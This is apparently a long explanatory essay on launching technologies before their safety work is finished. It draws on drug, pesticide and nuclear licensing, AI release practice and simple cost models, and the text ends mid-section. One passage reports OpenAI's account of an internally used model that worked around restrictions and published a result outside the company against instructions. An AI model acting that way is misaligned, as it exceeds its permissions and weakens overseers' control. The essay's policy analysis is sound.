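# Launching a technology before its safety work is finished: conditional deployment and obligations that fall due later

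## What does it mean to launch with safety work still owed?

Conditional deployment means releasing a technology on the condition that remaining safety work is done later. A regulator, or sometimes the developer alone, decides that a product can go into use now and that a particular test, part, report or repair can follow. US regulators approve some drugs while trials are still due, and register some pesticides before they have all the data. France's Flamanville 3 reactor started up with a vessel lid that its operator has to replace. AI developers do something similar when they release a model before they finish testing it or building its safeguards.

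Each piece of safety work left unfinished at launch is a deferred obligation, a specific task that someone must finish by a later date or event.

### Licences and their conditions

Outside AI, most deferred obligations are attached to a licence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards for nuclear regulators, gives the usual definitions in its draft guide *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026). A licence is a legal document in which a regulator authorises specified activities. Licence conditions are legally binding requirements that the regulator adds to a particular licence, on top of the general rules. A licence may last for a fixed term or indefinitely, or it may cover a single stage such as construction. Other fields use different names for roughly the same thing, such as "approval" for a drug or "registration" for a pesticide.

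A licence condition creates a deferred obligation only when it specifies work that the licence holder has not yet done. Most conditions are instead standing rules about how to operate. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for instance, attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence and applies them from design through to decommissioning.

### The six parts of a conditional deployment

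In an invented case, a company wants to open a harbour crossing with a new battery-powered ferry. The automatic fire-extinguishing system for the battery room will arrive 120 days late, and the harbour authority agrees to let the ferry sail without it in the meantime. A complete set of terms for this agreement has six parts.

The rest of the arrangement depends on the safety claim made at launch. The company calculates that, with temporary precautions in place, the chance of a serious battery fire is one in a million per crossing. At 20 crossings a day, that comes to about 1 in 400 over the 120 days, and the authority accepts the figure. Such a claim covers only a limited period. US pesticide law has the same structure. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Conditional Pesticide Registration* explains that the agency must first find that using the product would not significantly increase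 the risk of unreasonable adverse effects while the missing data are being produced.

The extinguishing system is still unfinished. The terms should require it to be installed and able to fill the battery room with gas within 30 seconds, which is specific enough for an outsider to check. A term such as "improve fire safety" would be useless because nobody could fail to meet it.

Until the system arrives, a crew member watches the battery room with a thermal camera on every crossing, and the ferry carries half its normal load of passengers. These are interim safeguards, which stand in for the unfinished work. They are often weaker than what they replace, and a person keeping watch probably becomes less attentive out of boredom. Some schemes do without them. EPA's account of conditional registration, for example, lists none among the general requirements, so the scheme relies entirely on the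 finding that risk will stay low in the meantime.

The due date is day 120, but the terms could name an event instead. Under *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), from the British nuclear regulator ONR, a company can receive a site licence before it has produced its pre-construction safety report, but it needs the report to justify starting any construction that matters for nuclear safety, typically the first structural concrete. An event like this can serve as a hold point, a stage that the company may not pass until a named party has agreed that it has met a condition. For a formal hold point, ONR instructs the licensee not to continue with an activity without ONR's written consent. If a calendar date passes with the work undone, the product stays in use unless someone acts, whereas at a hold point the project stops and the company that owes the work pays for the delay.

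A verifier, someone other than the party that owes the work, then decides whether it is complete. In the ferry's case, the verifier is an inspector from the harbour authority who watches a test discharge of the gas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates the two roles in its public database of studies owed after approval. According to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, a study counts as "submitted" once the company has sent in its final report, and as "fulfilled" only after the agency has reviewed the report and agreed that it meets the terms. A third label, "released", covers studies that FDA has excused because they are no longer feasible or would no longer provide useful information, so an obligation can be closed without a finished study.

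The last part is the consequence of default. If day 120 passes without a working system, the ferry's permit could end automatically under an expiry clause, or the authority could have the power to revoke it. Revocation is the weaker arrangement, because by day 120 commuters rely on the ferry and the authority would have to decide to take it away from them. Pesticide law uses revocation. If a registrant breaks its conditions, EPA has grounds to cancel the registration but may choose not to. Under ONR's *Licence condition handbook*, the regulator can likewise modify or withdraw a consent it has already given.

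Even an expiry clause has limits for a reactor, because the fuel and waste remain on the site after the licence expires. The draft IAEA guide advises regulators to set up mechanisms that prevent a licence from expiring, and to make sure the operator stays responsible for safety if it does.

Exposure is the amount of use, and so of risk, that accumulates while an obligation is open. In the ferry example, it is 2,400 crossings. Overrun is the time between the date an obligation was due and the date the company met it. If the extinguishing system arrives 240 days late and the ferry keeps sailing, the ferry will have made 7,200 crossings by then. The chance of a serious fire over the whole period will have risen from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 140, even if the crew never slackened. Nobody made a safety claim for the higher risk, so it matters how a regulator counts lateness. FDA measures delay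 against the original schedule, not revised ones, but a study that falls behind in one phase loses the "delayed" label if it is back on schedule in the next.

### Three practices that resemble it

Routine monitoring after launch has no end point, so it is not a deferred obligation, though it is the easiest duty to mistake for one. Drug makers, for example, collect reports of side effects, and *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups, advises developers to watch for misuse and unexpected harms once a model is in use. A useful test for a deferred obligation is whether anyone could have named, on launch day, the work that would complete it. Some safety studies pass this test even though they look like monitoring. The FDA can order a company to run a study to identify an unexpected serious risk when existing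 data point to one, and the study ends in a report that the agency can accept or reject.

Staged release means giving a product to growing groups of users, such as a hundred testers, then paying customers, then everyone. It limits exposure while the developer learns. A developer may or may not still owe safety work, whether it releases in stages or to everyone at once. Staged release becomes a way to enforce that obligation when the developer may not widen access until somebody has confirmed that a named piece of work is complete, which makes the boundary between two groups of users a hold point.

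A new law that gives existing products time to comply is different again, because the products met the rules of their day and the legislature changed those rules afterwards. Under the federal rules in eCFR, the online code of US regulations, new statutes, rules or orders can change the terms of a reactor licence already in force. US operators accept this possibility from the start, but they did not launch their reactors on a promise to satisfy rules that did not yet exist.

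Conditional registration of pesticides in the United States combines a transition rule with conditional deployment. In 1972 Congress required enough data to show that a pesticide would not cause unreasonable harm. As scientific standards rose, EPA had to refuse new products for lack of data while identical older products with the same gap stayed on sale. Congress created conditional registration in 1978 to end that anomaly. EPA describes conditional registrations of these near-copies as relatively common. They are partly a transition rule, because the new product's data are due no later than the older product's. A pesticide with a new active ingredient is a clearer case of conditional deployment. To register one conditionally, EPA must find that there has not been enough time to produce the data since it first required them, that use in the meantime poses no unreasonable environmental risk,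 and that the use is in the public interest.

### Four kinds of deferred obligation

What is missing at launch can be evidence, hardware or another safeguard, a document, or the repair of a fault that everyone knows about.

The risk of an early launch is hardest to estimate when the unfinished work is a study, because the regulator needs the results to know how large the risk is. The results may also be unfavourable. EPA's rule for new active ingredients therefore requires that the registrant deliver the data on time and that the data not show the product reaching the agency's risk limits. The importance of the missing evidence varies widely. Under the accelerated approval rule of 1992, FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that reasonably predicts benefit to patients. Whether the drug works remains an open question until a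 later trial confirms the benefit. Many other postponed studies address smaller questions. U.S. Pharmacist's *FDA Postmarketing Surveillance*, drawing on an FDA evaluation from 2008, reports that the most common reason for leaving a study until after approval, which applied to 33% of them, was that the issue needed further definition but did not affect the agency's judgement on safety and efficacy.

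When the missing safety work is hardware, the danger is usually well understood. The ferry company knows what a battery fire is and what puts one out. The risk is that an accident happens before the equipment is installed, so it depends on how good the interim safeguard is and how long the wait lasts. According to the draft IAEA guide, regulators in some countries may ask a nuclear licensee to build additional facilities on a site after issuing the licence. Close equivalents in AI are a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a system that detects misuse.

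A missing document may carry almost no risk or a good deal. If engineers have done the analysis and are only writing it up, the delay mostly just keeps outsiders from checking it. If writing the document means doing the analysis, the safety evidence is missing too. The British pre-construction report is of the second kind, but deferring it is still fairly safe because it is due long before any nuclear fuel is on the site.

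Unlike in all of these cases, the hazard in a known fault is already present in the product. Engineers can therefore study the defect, estimate how it will behave and design an interim safeguard. But a crack or a weak weld can get worse with use, so waiting may raise the daily risk as well as add days of exposure. For such cases, the draft IAEA guide allows the regulator, after a safety reassessment, to halt the installation or let it continue under specific conditions, including measures the operator must take within a set time.

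The kinds of unfinished safety work can overlap. When nobody has found the cause of a fault, both the repair and the evidence are missing, and the fault probably deserves as much caution as the more serious of those two gaps would on its own.

### Who sets the obligation

A legislature can impose a deferred obligation directly or give a regulator the power to do so. US law does both for drugs. Brennan (2018), in *Majority of Open PMRs and PMCs Progressing on Schedule, FDA Report Shows*, distinguishes two kinds of study. A postmarketing requirement is a study that a statute or regulation obliges the company to run, while a postmarketing commitment is one that the company agrees to in writing but that no statute or regulation requires.

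The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly distinguishes obligations from commitments. An obligation is legally binding, and a reactor operator generally cannot change it without the agency's prior approval. A commitment is a written promise that the operator tracks and can change through its own procedures. Because a commitment is not legally binding, NRC (2013) instructs staff not to base any part of an approval on one. If an approval depends on such a promise, staff must turn it into an obligation or write it into one of the plant's mandatory licensing documents.

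The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) found that staff did not consistently understand what a commitment was and that the agency had no systematic way of tracking them, although staff estimated that each plant made between 3 and 10 a year. When an operator breaks a commitment, the agency can issue a Notice of Deviation, a mild sanction in which it asks the operator for an explanation. NRC staff told the auditors that they had issued none for an unfulfilled commitment since 2007. Operators may have kept their commitments, but the agency was badly placed to know because it was not tracking them systematically.

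Developers also set obligations for themselves. In AI, they do this mainly through safety frameworks, which are published company policies on which safeguards will apply at which level of capability. Partnership on AI considers it baseline practice for a developer to have a process that defines, among other things, when it should not release a model at all. But unless an outside party has a role, the company that owes the work also decides whether it is complete, so the arrangement lacks the fifth of the six parts in the ferry example.

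*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed something closer to the nuclear model for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A developer would need a licence to deploy a model widely, and would keep the licence only while it could show that it met set safety standards. In AI, "licence" can also mean a software licence, which *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes as a copyright tool that lets others reuse a work if they accept certain terms. That kind of licence puts duties on the users rather than the developer.

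### How AI models reach their users

Developers release AI models in two main ways. With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor how people use the model, quickly add a filter, or shut off access. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it.

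Many developers also publish a system card (or model card), a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but the timing varies. In *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on an image generator, Google DeepMind says it prepares internal model cards before release and issues external cards "on an ongoing basis". When a card appears after launch, outsiders cannot easily tell until they read it whether the tests were unfinished at launch or only the document was late.

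Releasing a model's weights openly changes which safety work a developer can sensibly defer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible and concludes that this makes every step before release more important. Partnership on AI notes that the original developer effectively cannot decommission systems that others build on the weights. A software licence can forbid harmful uses, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that these terms are hard to enforce on a downloadable model because the owner cannot fully monitor how people use it.

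For an open-weight model, revocation and expiry clauses can stop the developer from distributing further copies but do little about the copies already released. The developer could still publish a late system card or finish a late study, but could not recall the model if the study revealed a serious danger. A missing safeguard is a worse problem, because nobody can add it to copies that other people hold, and users can remove most of the original safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies filtering dangerous material out of the training data as the protection that is currently hardest to remove, and developers have to do this before the model exists. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deferring the release of models that cannot meet concrete, testable safety criteria.

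## When is it justified to launch before the safety work is finished?

A company is justified in launching before it finishes the safety work if the public gains more from having the product early than it loses from using it unfinished. This depends both on how dangerous the product is at launch and on how late the company finishes the work.

### What an overrun costs

A small model with illustrative numbers makes the comparison exact. Let b be the product's monthly benefit and H0 its expected monthly harm until the company completes the safety work, when expected monthly harm falls to H1. All three are in millions of pounds. Waiting for the work would delay the launch by T months, and S is the number of months the work overruns if the company launches first. The model assumes that a company that waits always finishes after T months, and that a product already on the market stays in use during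 the overrun.

Launching first gives the public T extra months of the product, each worth b − H0. After month T the comparison changes, because people would by then have had the finished product if the company had waited. Each month of overrun therefore costs H0 − H1, the harm that the missing work would have prevented. Launching first wins if

(b − H0)T > (H0 − H1)S

With b = 10, H0 = 6, H1 = 1 and T = 12, the early months are worth £48 million and each month of overrun costs £5 million, so an overrun of more than 9.6 months outweighs the gain from launching early. If the company takes two years to finish work it promised in one, the public ends up £12 million worse off than if the company had waited, even though the benefit exceeded the harm in every month of use. Showing that an unfinished product is better than no product is therefore not enough to justify launching it.

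The break-even point moves quickly with H0:

| Monthly harm while the work is missing (H0) | Value of 12 early months | Cost of each month of overrun | Break-even overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 | 3 | 24 months |
| 6 | 48 | 5 | 9.6 months |
| 8 | 24 | 7 | 3.4 months |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | none |

A good interim safeguard can greatly lengthen the delay the public can tolerate. If it halves the monthly harm from 8 to 4, the tolerable delay rises from about three months to two years.

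The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that waiting guarantees completion. Suppose the work would have run a year late whether or not the company launched. Launching first would then leave the public £96 million better off, because it would provide 24 extra months of benefit worth £4 million each at no cost. Only delay caused by the launch counts against launching early. Supporters of early launch can argue that difficult research runs late anyway. The usual reply is that a company with no product on sale has a strong reason to finish the work, and loses much of that reason once it launches.

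### What people lose by waiting

The simplest argument for launching first is that the benefit may be very large. A patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment may die before the safety work is finished. Waiting does irreversible harm to that patient, and this harm is easy to overlook because the deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented look like ordinary deaths from the disease.

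Waiting protects people only if it keeps the hazard away from them. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, but an AI developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic, for example, began using its model Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released it to the public four months later. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, criticises this kind of delay.

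The post is mainly about AI systems that automate AI research. If such a system has goals that nobody intended, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on to the successor it builds. By the time the company decides whether to release the successor, it may be too late to correct the problem. Holding back only the public release would leave this process running while outsiders knew less about it. On this view, public access spreads power more widely and gives safety researchers better systems to work with. The post tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

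In the model, waiting therefore also causes harm. If internal use causes £2 million of expected harm a month before the public launch, the break-even overrun rises from 9.6 to 14.4 months.

The strength of the case against delaying public release depends on which danger is greatest. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that, in the near term, delay probably helps against deliberate misuse, such as using the model to help make a biological weapon, but it considers the longer-term effect unclear or negative. The post also says that perhaps the largest drawback of public release is that other companies can use the model to speed up their own AI research. The case against delay does not apply to a developer that also stops using the model internally.

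### What only real use can teach

Some risks go undetected before launch because tests are small. A side effect that occurs in one user in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 people. Among 100,000 users, it should appear about ten times.

OpenAI makes a broader version of this argument for AI. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI, which called for great caution with early systems. It at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

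The argument holds only if each model resembles the last closely enough for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI acknowledges that the lessons may not carry over, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that a future model's risks could outweigh its benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users or controlled settings. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, objected to where the statement placed the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence would be hard to obtain before release for any danger that only appears in use.

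A later episode at OpenAI gives the argument some support. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its staff a model that can work on one task for very long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to reach its goal, which the company's existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

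This is OpenAI's own account, and it describes a small trial that the company could stop at any time. It is good evidence that laboratory tests miss problems, but much weaker evidence for a public launch, because a few monitored users were enough to find this one.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) examines how much a launch can teach and whether anyone can act on the lesson. In its model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, wider use in the first period makes the planner more likely to find out before the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, that the technology has a 70% chance of also causing damage of 16 per period, and that full use reveals whether it is harmful. The first period loses 1.2 on average. If the planner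 can withdraw a harmful technology, use continues only in the 30% of cases where there is no damage, which adds 3 on average. The launch is then worth 1.8 overall, so it is justified even though the technology is probably harmful. If withdrawal is impossible, the second period also loses 1.2 on average and the launch is a mistake.

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", where knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes lab learning and finds that adoption should be gradual. It also finds that when damage is large and grows with a technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. A large b is therefore not always a reason to hurry, since the capability that makes b large can also raise H0.

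### Trying out unfinished safety practices

Safety practices may also improve faster when companies try them early, as Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Nuclear risk assessment covers a defined set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and a drug trial measures effects chosen in advance. AI has a much wider and vaguer range of possible harms. To know how much a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, for example, researchers would need to know which steps it helps with, for which kinds of people, and whether safeguards would stop them. They may not have the data to answer these questions until a dangerous model exists. Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades to develop.

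Karnofsky therefore recommends that companies adopt rough safety frameworks now and revise them often. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all described their first frameworks as preliminary. He suggests judging such documents by how often companies revise them and whether they eventually resolve the open questions they list. When he wrote, he found few public revisions. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

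Karnofsky argues for releasing safety practices early, not models. He does reject holding back AI development until risk management is mature, because the wait could be so long. But a company could publish a rough framework, try it on a model in the laboratory, and still keep that model off the market until a particular test is complete. If the company launches the model instead, a framework on its first trial is a weak interim safeguard, since nobody yet knows how well it works.

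He is more cautious about law, because every revision of a statute means a new political fight. His suggestions include requiring outside audits while leaving the details to companies, and creating public institutes that can publish findings but have limited enforcement powers.

### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

Economists worked out the basic case for waiting in the 1970s by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that permanently destroys a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In both cases, a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages makes irreversible choices too often.

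A planner is deciding whether to dam a valley. In a year, she will learn whether the dam would be worth 10 more than the untouched valley or 6 less, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average is a gain of 2, so she builds now if she considers only the average. If she instead waits a year and builds only if the news is good, she can expect a gain of 5. The difference of 3 is the option value, which is defined in general as the expected value of choosing after learning, minus the value of the best choice made without taking the chance to learn into account. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value is never negative and does not depend on risk aversion.

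Waiting can still be the wrong choice. If the dam produced more than 3 in its first year, the planner should build at once. Arrow and Fisher said explicitly that an irreversible action may be worth taking, and that irreversibility only reduces the benefits counted in its favor. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as the patient's case shows. OECD guidance notes that money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, may be impossible to recover, so a protective policy can also have irreversible effects.

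The valley example assumes that people will learn the same things whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. In dependent learning, people find out only by going ahead, which strengthens the case for doing at least some of the project. Oil companies, for example, drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field holds commercial quantities. But Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning often describes environmental damage better, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Where learning does require development, the planner has to ask how much development it requires, since an exploratory well costs far less than a whole oilfield.

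This distinction settles much of the dispute between OpenAI and its critics. A deferred animal study or laboratory test is independent learning, so a company cannot defend an early launch by saying it needs the launch to get the answer. Finding out how thousands of strangers will try to misuse a model is closer to dependent learning, though a company may find out much of this from a limited release.

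Withdrawing a product does not always undo the launch. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economic model of research and development, treats knowledge as permanent, because people who have learned to make bombs will always know how. In the internal trial that OpenAI described, a model went against its instructions and published a technical result outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was harmless, but a dangerous one would have spread the same way.

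If a developer releases an open-weight model without a necessary safeguard, the overrun lasts as long as people use the copies already in circulation. With the original numbers and five more years of use after the due date, launching first loses £252 million.

### Catastrophic harm

A small chance of a very large loss can determine whether an early launch is justified. Suppose the unfinished product also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of an accident costing £4 billion, and that the missing work would remove this danger. The expected harm rises by £4 million a month, which takes H0 from 6 to 10. The early months then bring no net benefit, even if the company finishes on time. If the monthly chance is 1 in 10,000, H0 is only 6.4 and the break-even overrun is 8 months.

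Watching the product in use will not reveal which figure is right, because a year without an accident has a probability of 98.8% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one. The argument for learning from real use is therefore strongest for frequent, moderate harms and weakest for rare disasters, where the first clear signal may be the disaster itself. Near misses and failed safeguards can give earlier warning, but only if somebody is looking for them and understands how they could lead to an accident.

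An average may also be the wrong measure for the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe ends a society, nobody can compensate the victims or apply the lesson afterwards. One alternative is to cap the probability directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a cap on the monthly chance of permanently losing human control over AI. Even a low monthly chance accumulates, so a constant 1% a month becomes about 11% over a year.

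Gan's paper tests the assumption that waiting gets the safety work done, though it is about slowing the development of more powerful models, not about when to release a finished one. In his main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and the rules allow a further 12, which sets a deadline of 30 months. To meet the cap on danger, safety research must halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even if a developer put all its computing power into safety. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline.

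Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan bases his scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, so the figures illustrate the trade-off and do not forecast it. One plan that puts safety research first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 8% figure assumes the lowest research productivity at which the plan can meet both promises. At lower productivity, the same delay would produce less safety than the rules require.

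### When nobody knows how dangerous the product is

The unfinished work is often the study that would measure H0. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the monthly harm is 2 and a 25% chance that it is 18. The average is still 6, so if the product stays on the market whatever happens, the average result and the break-even overrun of 9.6 months don't change.

The power to withdraw the product raises the break-even overrun to about 23 months, if one month of use shows whether the product is harmful and the company then removes a harmful product until it finishes the work. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding the long period in the bad case when the product does more harm than good. A regulator gets none of this benefit if it cannot detect the harm or is unwilling to remove a product that people rely on.

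Overruns may also be longest when the danger is greatest. A serious fault is often hard to repair, and a company has little reason to hurry a study that it expects to go badly. Suppose the overrun is 4 months if the product is safe and 20 if it is dangerous. The average is 8 months, which is within the limit of 9.6. But if the product stays in use, launching first loses £40 million on average, whereas it would gain £8 million if the overrun were 8 months in both cases. Multiplying the average danger by the average delay misses this loss because it ignores the link between danger and longer delays.

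Critics of early launch are therefore right to worry that an unfinished piece of safety work may prove decisive, although the FDA's 2008 evaluation of postponed drug studies showed that many do not. A regulator can identify the decisive ones before launch by asking whether any plausible result would have led it to refuse permission. If so, the company is asking to launch without knowing whether the product should be on the market.

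### Who bears the risk

The model adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them, so a positive total does not show that a launch is fair to everyone it puts at risk. A patient who takes a new drug accepts some of its risk in return for a chance of recovery, but people who live near a reactor, or whose hospital is attacked by someone using an AI model, may never have agreed to the risk.

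It also makes the company a poor judge of whether its own early launch is justified. Suppose it receives the full benefit in the original example but bears only a third of the harm. Launching first is then worthwhile for the company until the overrun reaches 57.6 months, while the limit for society is still 9.6 months.

The consent objection is strong, but on its own it would rule out almost every technology, including many whose absence also harms people who did not choose to wait. It is more workable to require that someone representing the people at risk count their losses and have the power to refuse the launch. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) have the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial, and then, after a trial, whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that taxing developers for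 expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a cap on how fast a company may expand a technology. In the model, people learn both from using the technology and as time passes, and nobody can reverse an expansion. The company may ignore some of the harm to others, or gain more than its share if things go well. The regulator sets a limit for each period and adjusts it as evidence arrives, and the company may expand more slowly than the limit allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result across the different ways a company might learn and the different preferences it might have. If the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to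 abandon later.

The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of use and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set that limit. In practice, their rule looks like a staged release with a hold point at each stage.

### When launching first is justified

The product's benefits must outweigh even a cautious estimate of the harm it could do before the safety work is finished, given how well the interim safeguards will work in practice. US pesticide law requires a version of this test before a conditional registration. The regulator should also have enough evidence already to rule out a catastrophe that only the missing safety work would prevent. If it doesn't, the company should finish that work before launching, because neither a deadline for the work nor a later withdrawal of the product would repair the damage.

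The likely overrun has to be shorter than the break-even point. A realistic estimate comes from how late similar work has been, since the company's promised date is the one most likely to be optimistic. The regulator should also check what happens if the most dangerous case takes the longest to resolve. Where the harm is uncertain, somebody must be able to detect it and take the product out of use, and doing so must end the danger.

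A company that launches to learn should show that it cannot get the information any other way, and should launch only as widely as it needs to get it. People outside the company who bear the risk need someone with the power to refuse the launch on their behalf.

The ferry with the missing extinguishing system could meet these conditions, because engineers understand the fire risk and the harbour authority can stop the next crossing, although the overrun weakens its case. An open-weight model that still lacks a safeguard against catastrophic misuse fails them on the day of release, even if the developer intends to finish the safeguard soon.

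## How does nuclear licensing decide what may stay open at start-up?

A company can leave large parts of its safety case unfinished during construction, because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. Before fuel loading, and again before each large rise in power, the regulator can stop the project until the company supplies the missing work. A few safety items remain unfinished even then. Others arise years later, when a running plant turns out to have a fault and the operator would rather not shut down to repair it.

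### Building first and proving safety later

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a two-step licensing process for US power reactors. A company obtained a construction permit, built the plant, and then applied for a licence to operate it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished the agency in 1974. It had to decide how much it needed to know about a plant before permitting construction.

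The U.S. Supreme Court case *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) centered on regulation 50.35 of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Under this rule, an applicant who could not yet supply some technical information had to list what was missing, explain why, and estimate when it would be available. The AEC could then issue a provisional permit if it was satisfied that the missing information would be supplied and already had enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. Before the plant could operate, the AEC had to make a second finding, about the final design.

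The company could therefore defer the rest of the safety case until the operating licence, which was the hold point. The Act also required every construction permit to state a latest completion date. The permit expired if the company missed that date, unless the AEC extended it for good cause.

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fissionable material than it uses. The plant, later known as Fermi 1, would stand on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 miles from the centre of Toledo. The AEC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was, in the Court's words, "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe, but the AEC issued a provisional permit that August without a public hearing.

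Three labour unions objected. After long hearings, the AEC confirmed the permit in 1958 and again in 1959, both times on the condition that a full safety investigation precede operation. In 1960 an appeals court set the permit aside. It held that the AEC had to make the same definite safety finding before construction as before operation, and that it needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor so close to a large city.

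The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1961, seven to two. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied first on the wording of regulation 50.35, which required a more tentative finding at the first step. He thought this was reasonable because reactor technology was changing quickly and a problem that looked insoluble at the start might be solved during construction. The AEC had also used the same procedure for all nine developmental power reactors it had permitted, and had described the procedure many times to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Brennan found no basis in the statute for the "compelling reasons" test.

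Brennan then addressed the unions' practical worry that the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent an enormous sum. He answered that the law gave the AEC no authority to consider the investment. The company was building at its own risk and might never receive a licence. Before it could operate, it had to file a complete hazards report, the advisory committee had to report publicly, and the unions could contest the licence at a hearing and afterwards in court. Even then the reactor could reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

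Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He read the Act as requiring a single safety finding, which the AEC had to make before construction. He relied partly on a Senate debate in which Hubert Humphrey withdrew an amendment on this point after the bill's manager assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Brennan thought the two senators were discussing hearings, not safety standards. Douglas also quoted the AEC's admission that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material.

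His best-known argument was that once a company has spent millions on construction, the momentum is on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Brennan replied that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers. That is a sound presumption for a court, but it doesn't show how the agency would behave. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, and Congress left the bill as it was. This supports Brennan's view of what Congress intended, but it is little evidence of whether the AEC would ever have refused.

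Fermi 1 got its operating licence and first sustained a chain reaction in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The reactor was running at well under a quarter of its licensed power, and no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped to the surroundings. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

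The accident bears only indirectly on the ruling, though it is often described as vindicating the dissent. The Court decided when the AEC had to make its final safety finding, and by 1966 the AEC had made it. An earlier finding would probably not have caught the fault, because by most accounts the designers added the zirconium plates late, as extra protection in case fuel melted. A definitive review in 1956 would therefore have examined a reactor without them. The accident does not show that the AEC overlooked a weakness in the finished plant because so much money had gone into it, which is the evidence one would need to support Douglas.

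The meltdown casts doubt on Brennan's confidence in the safeguards that were to come. The hazards report, the committee review and the operating licence all came before it, and none of them prevented it. Raising the power gradually may have helped, since fuel produces less heat at low power, but this limits the damage from an unknown fault without necessarily revealing the fault in time.

### When a temporary fire watch lasts for years

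The two-step system deals with work that is unfinished before start-up. It helps much less when a protection that everybody believed was complete is found not to work after the plant has begun supplying electricity. The operator must then repair it, but an interim safeguard can stay in place for as long as the regulator tolerates it.

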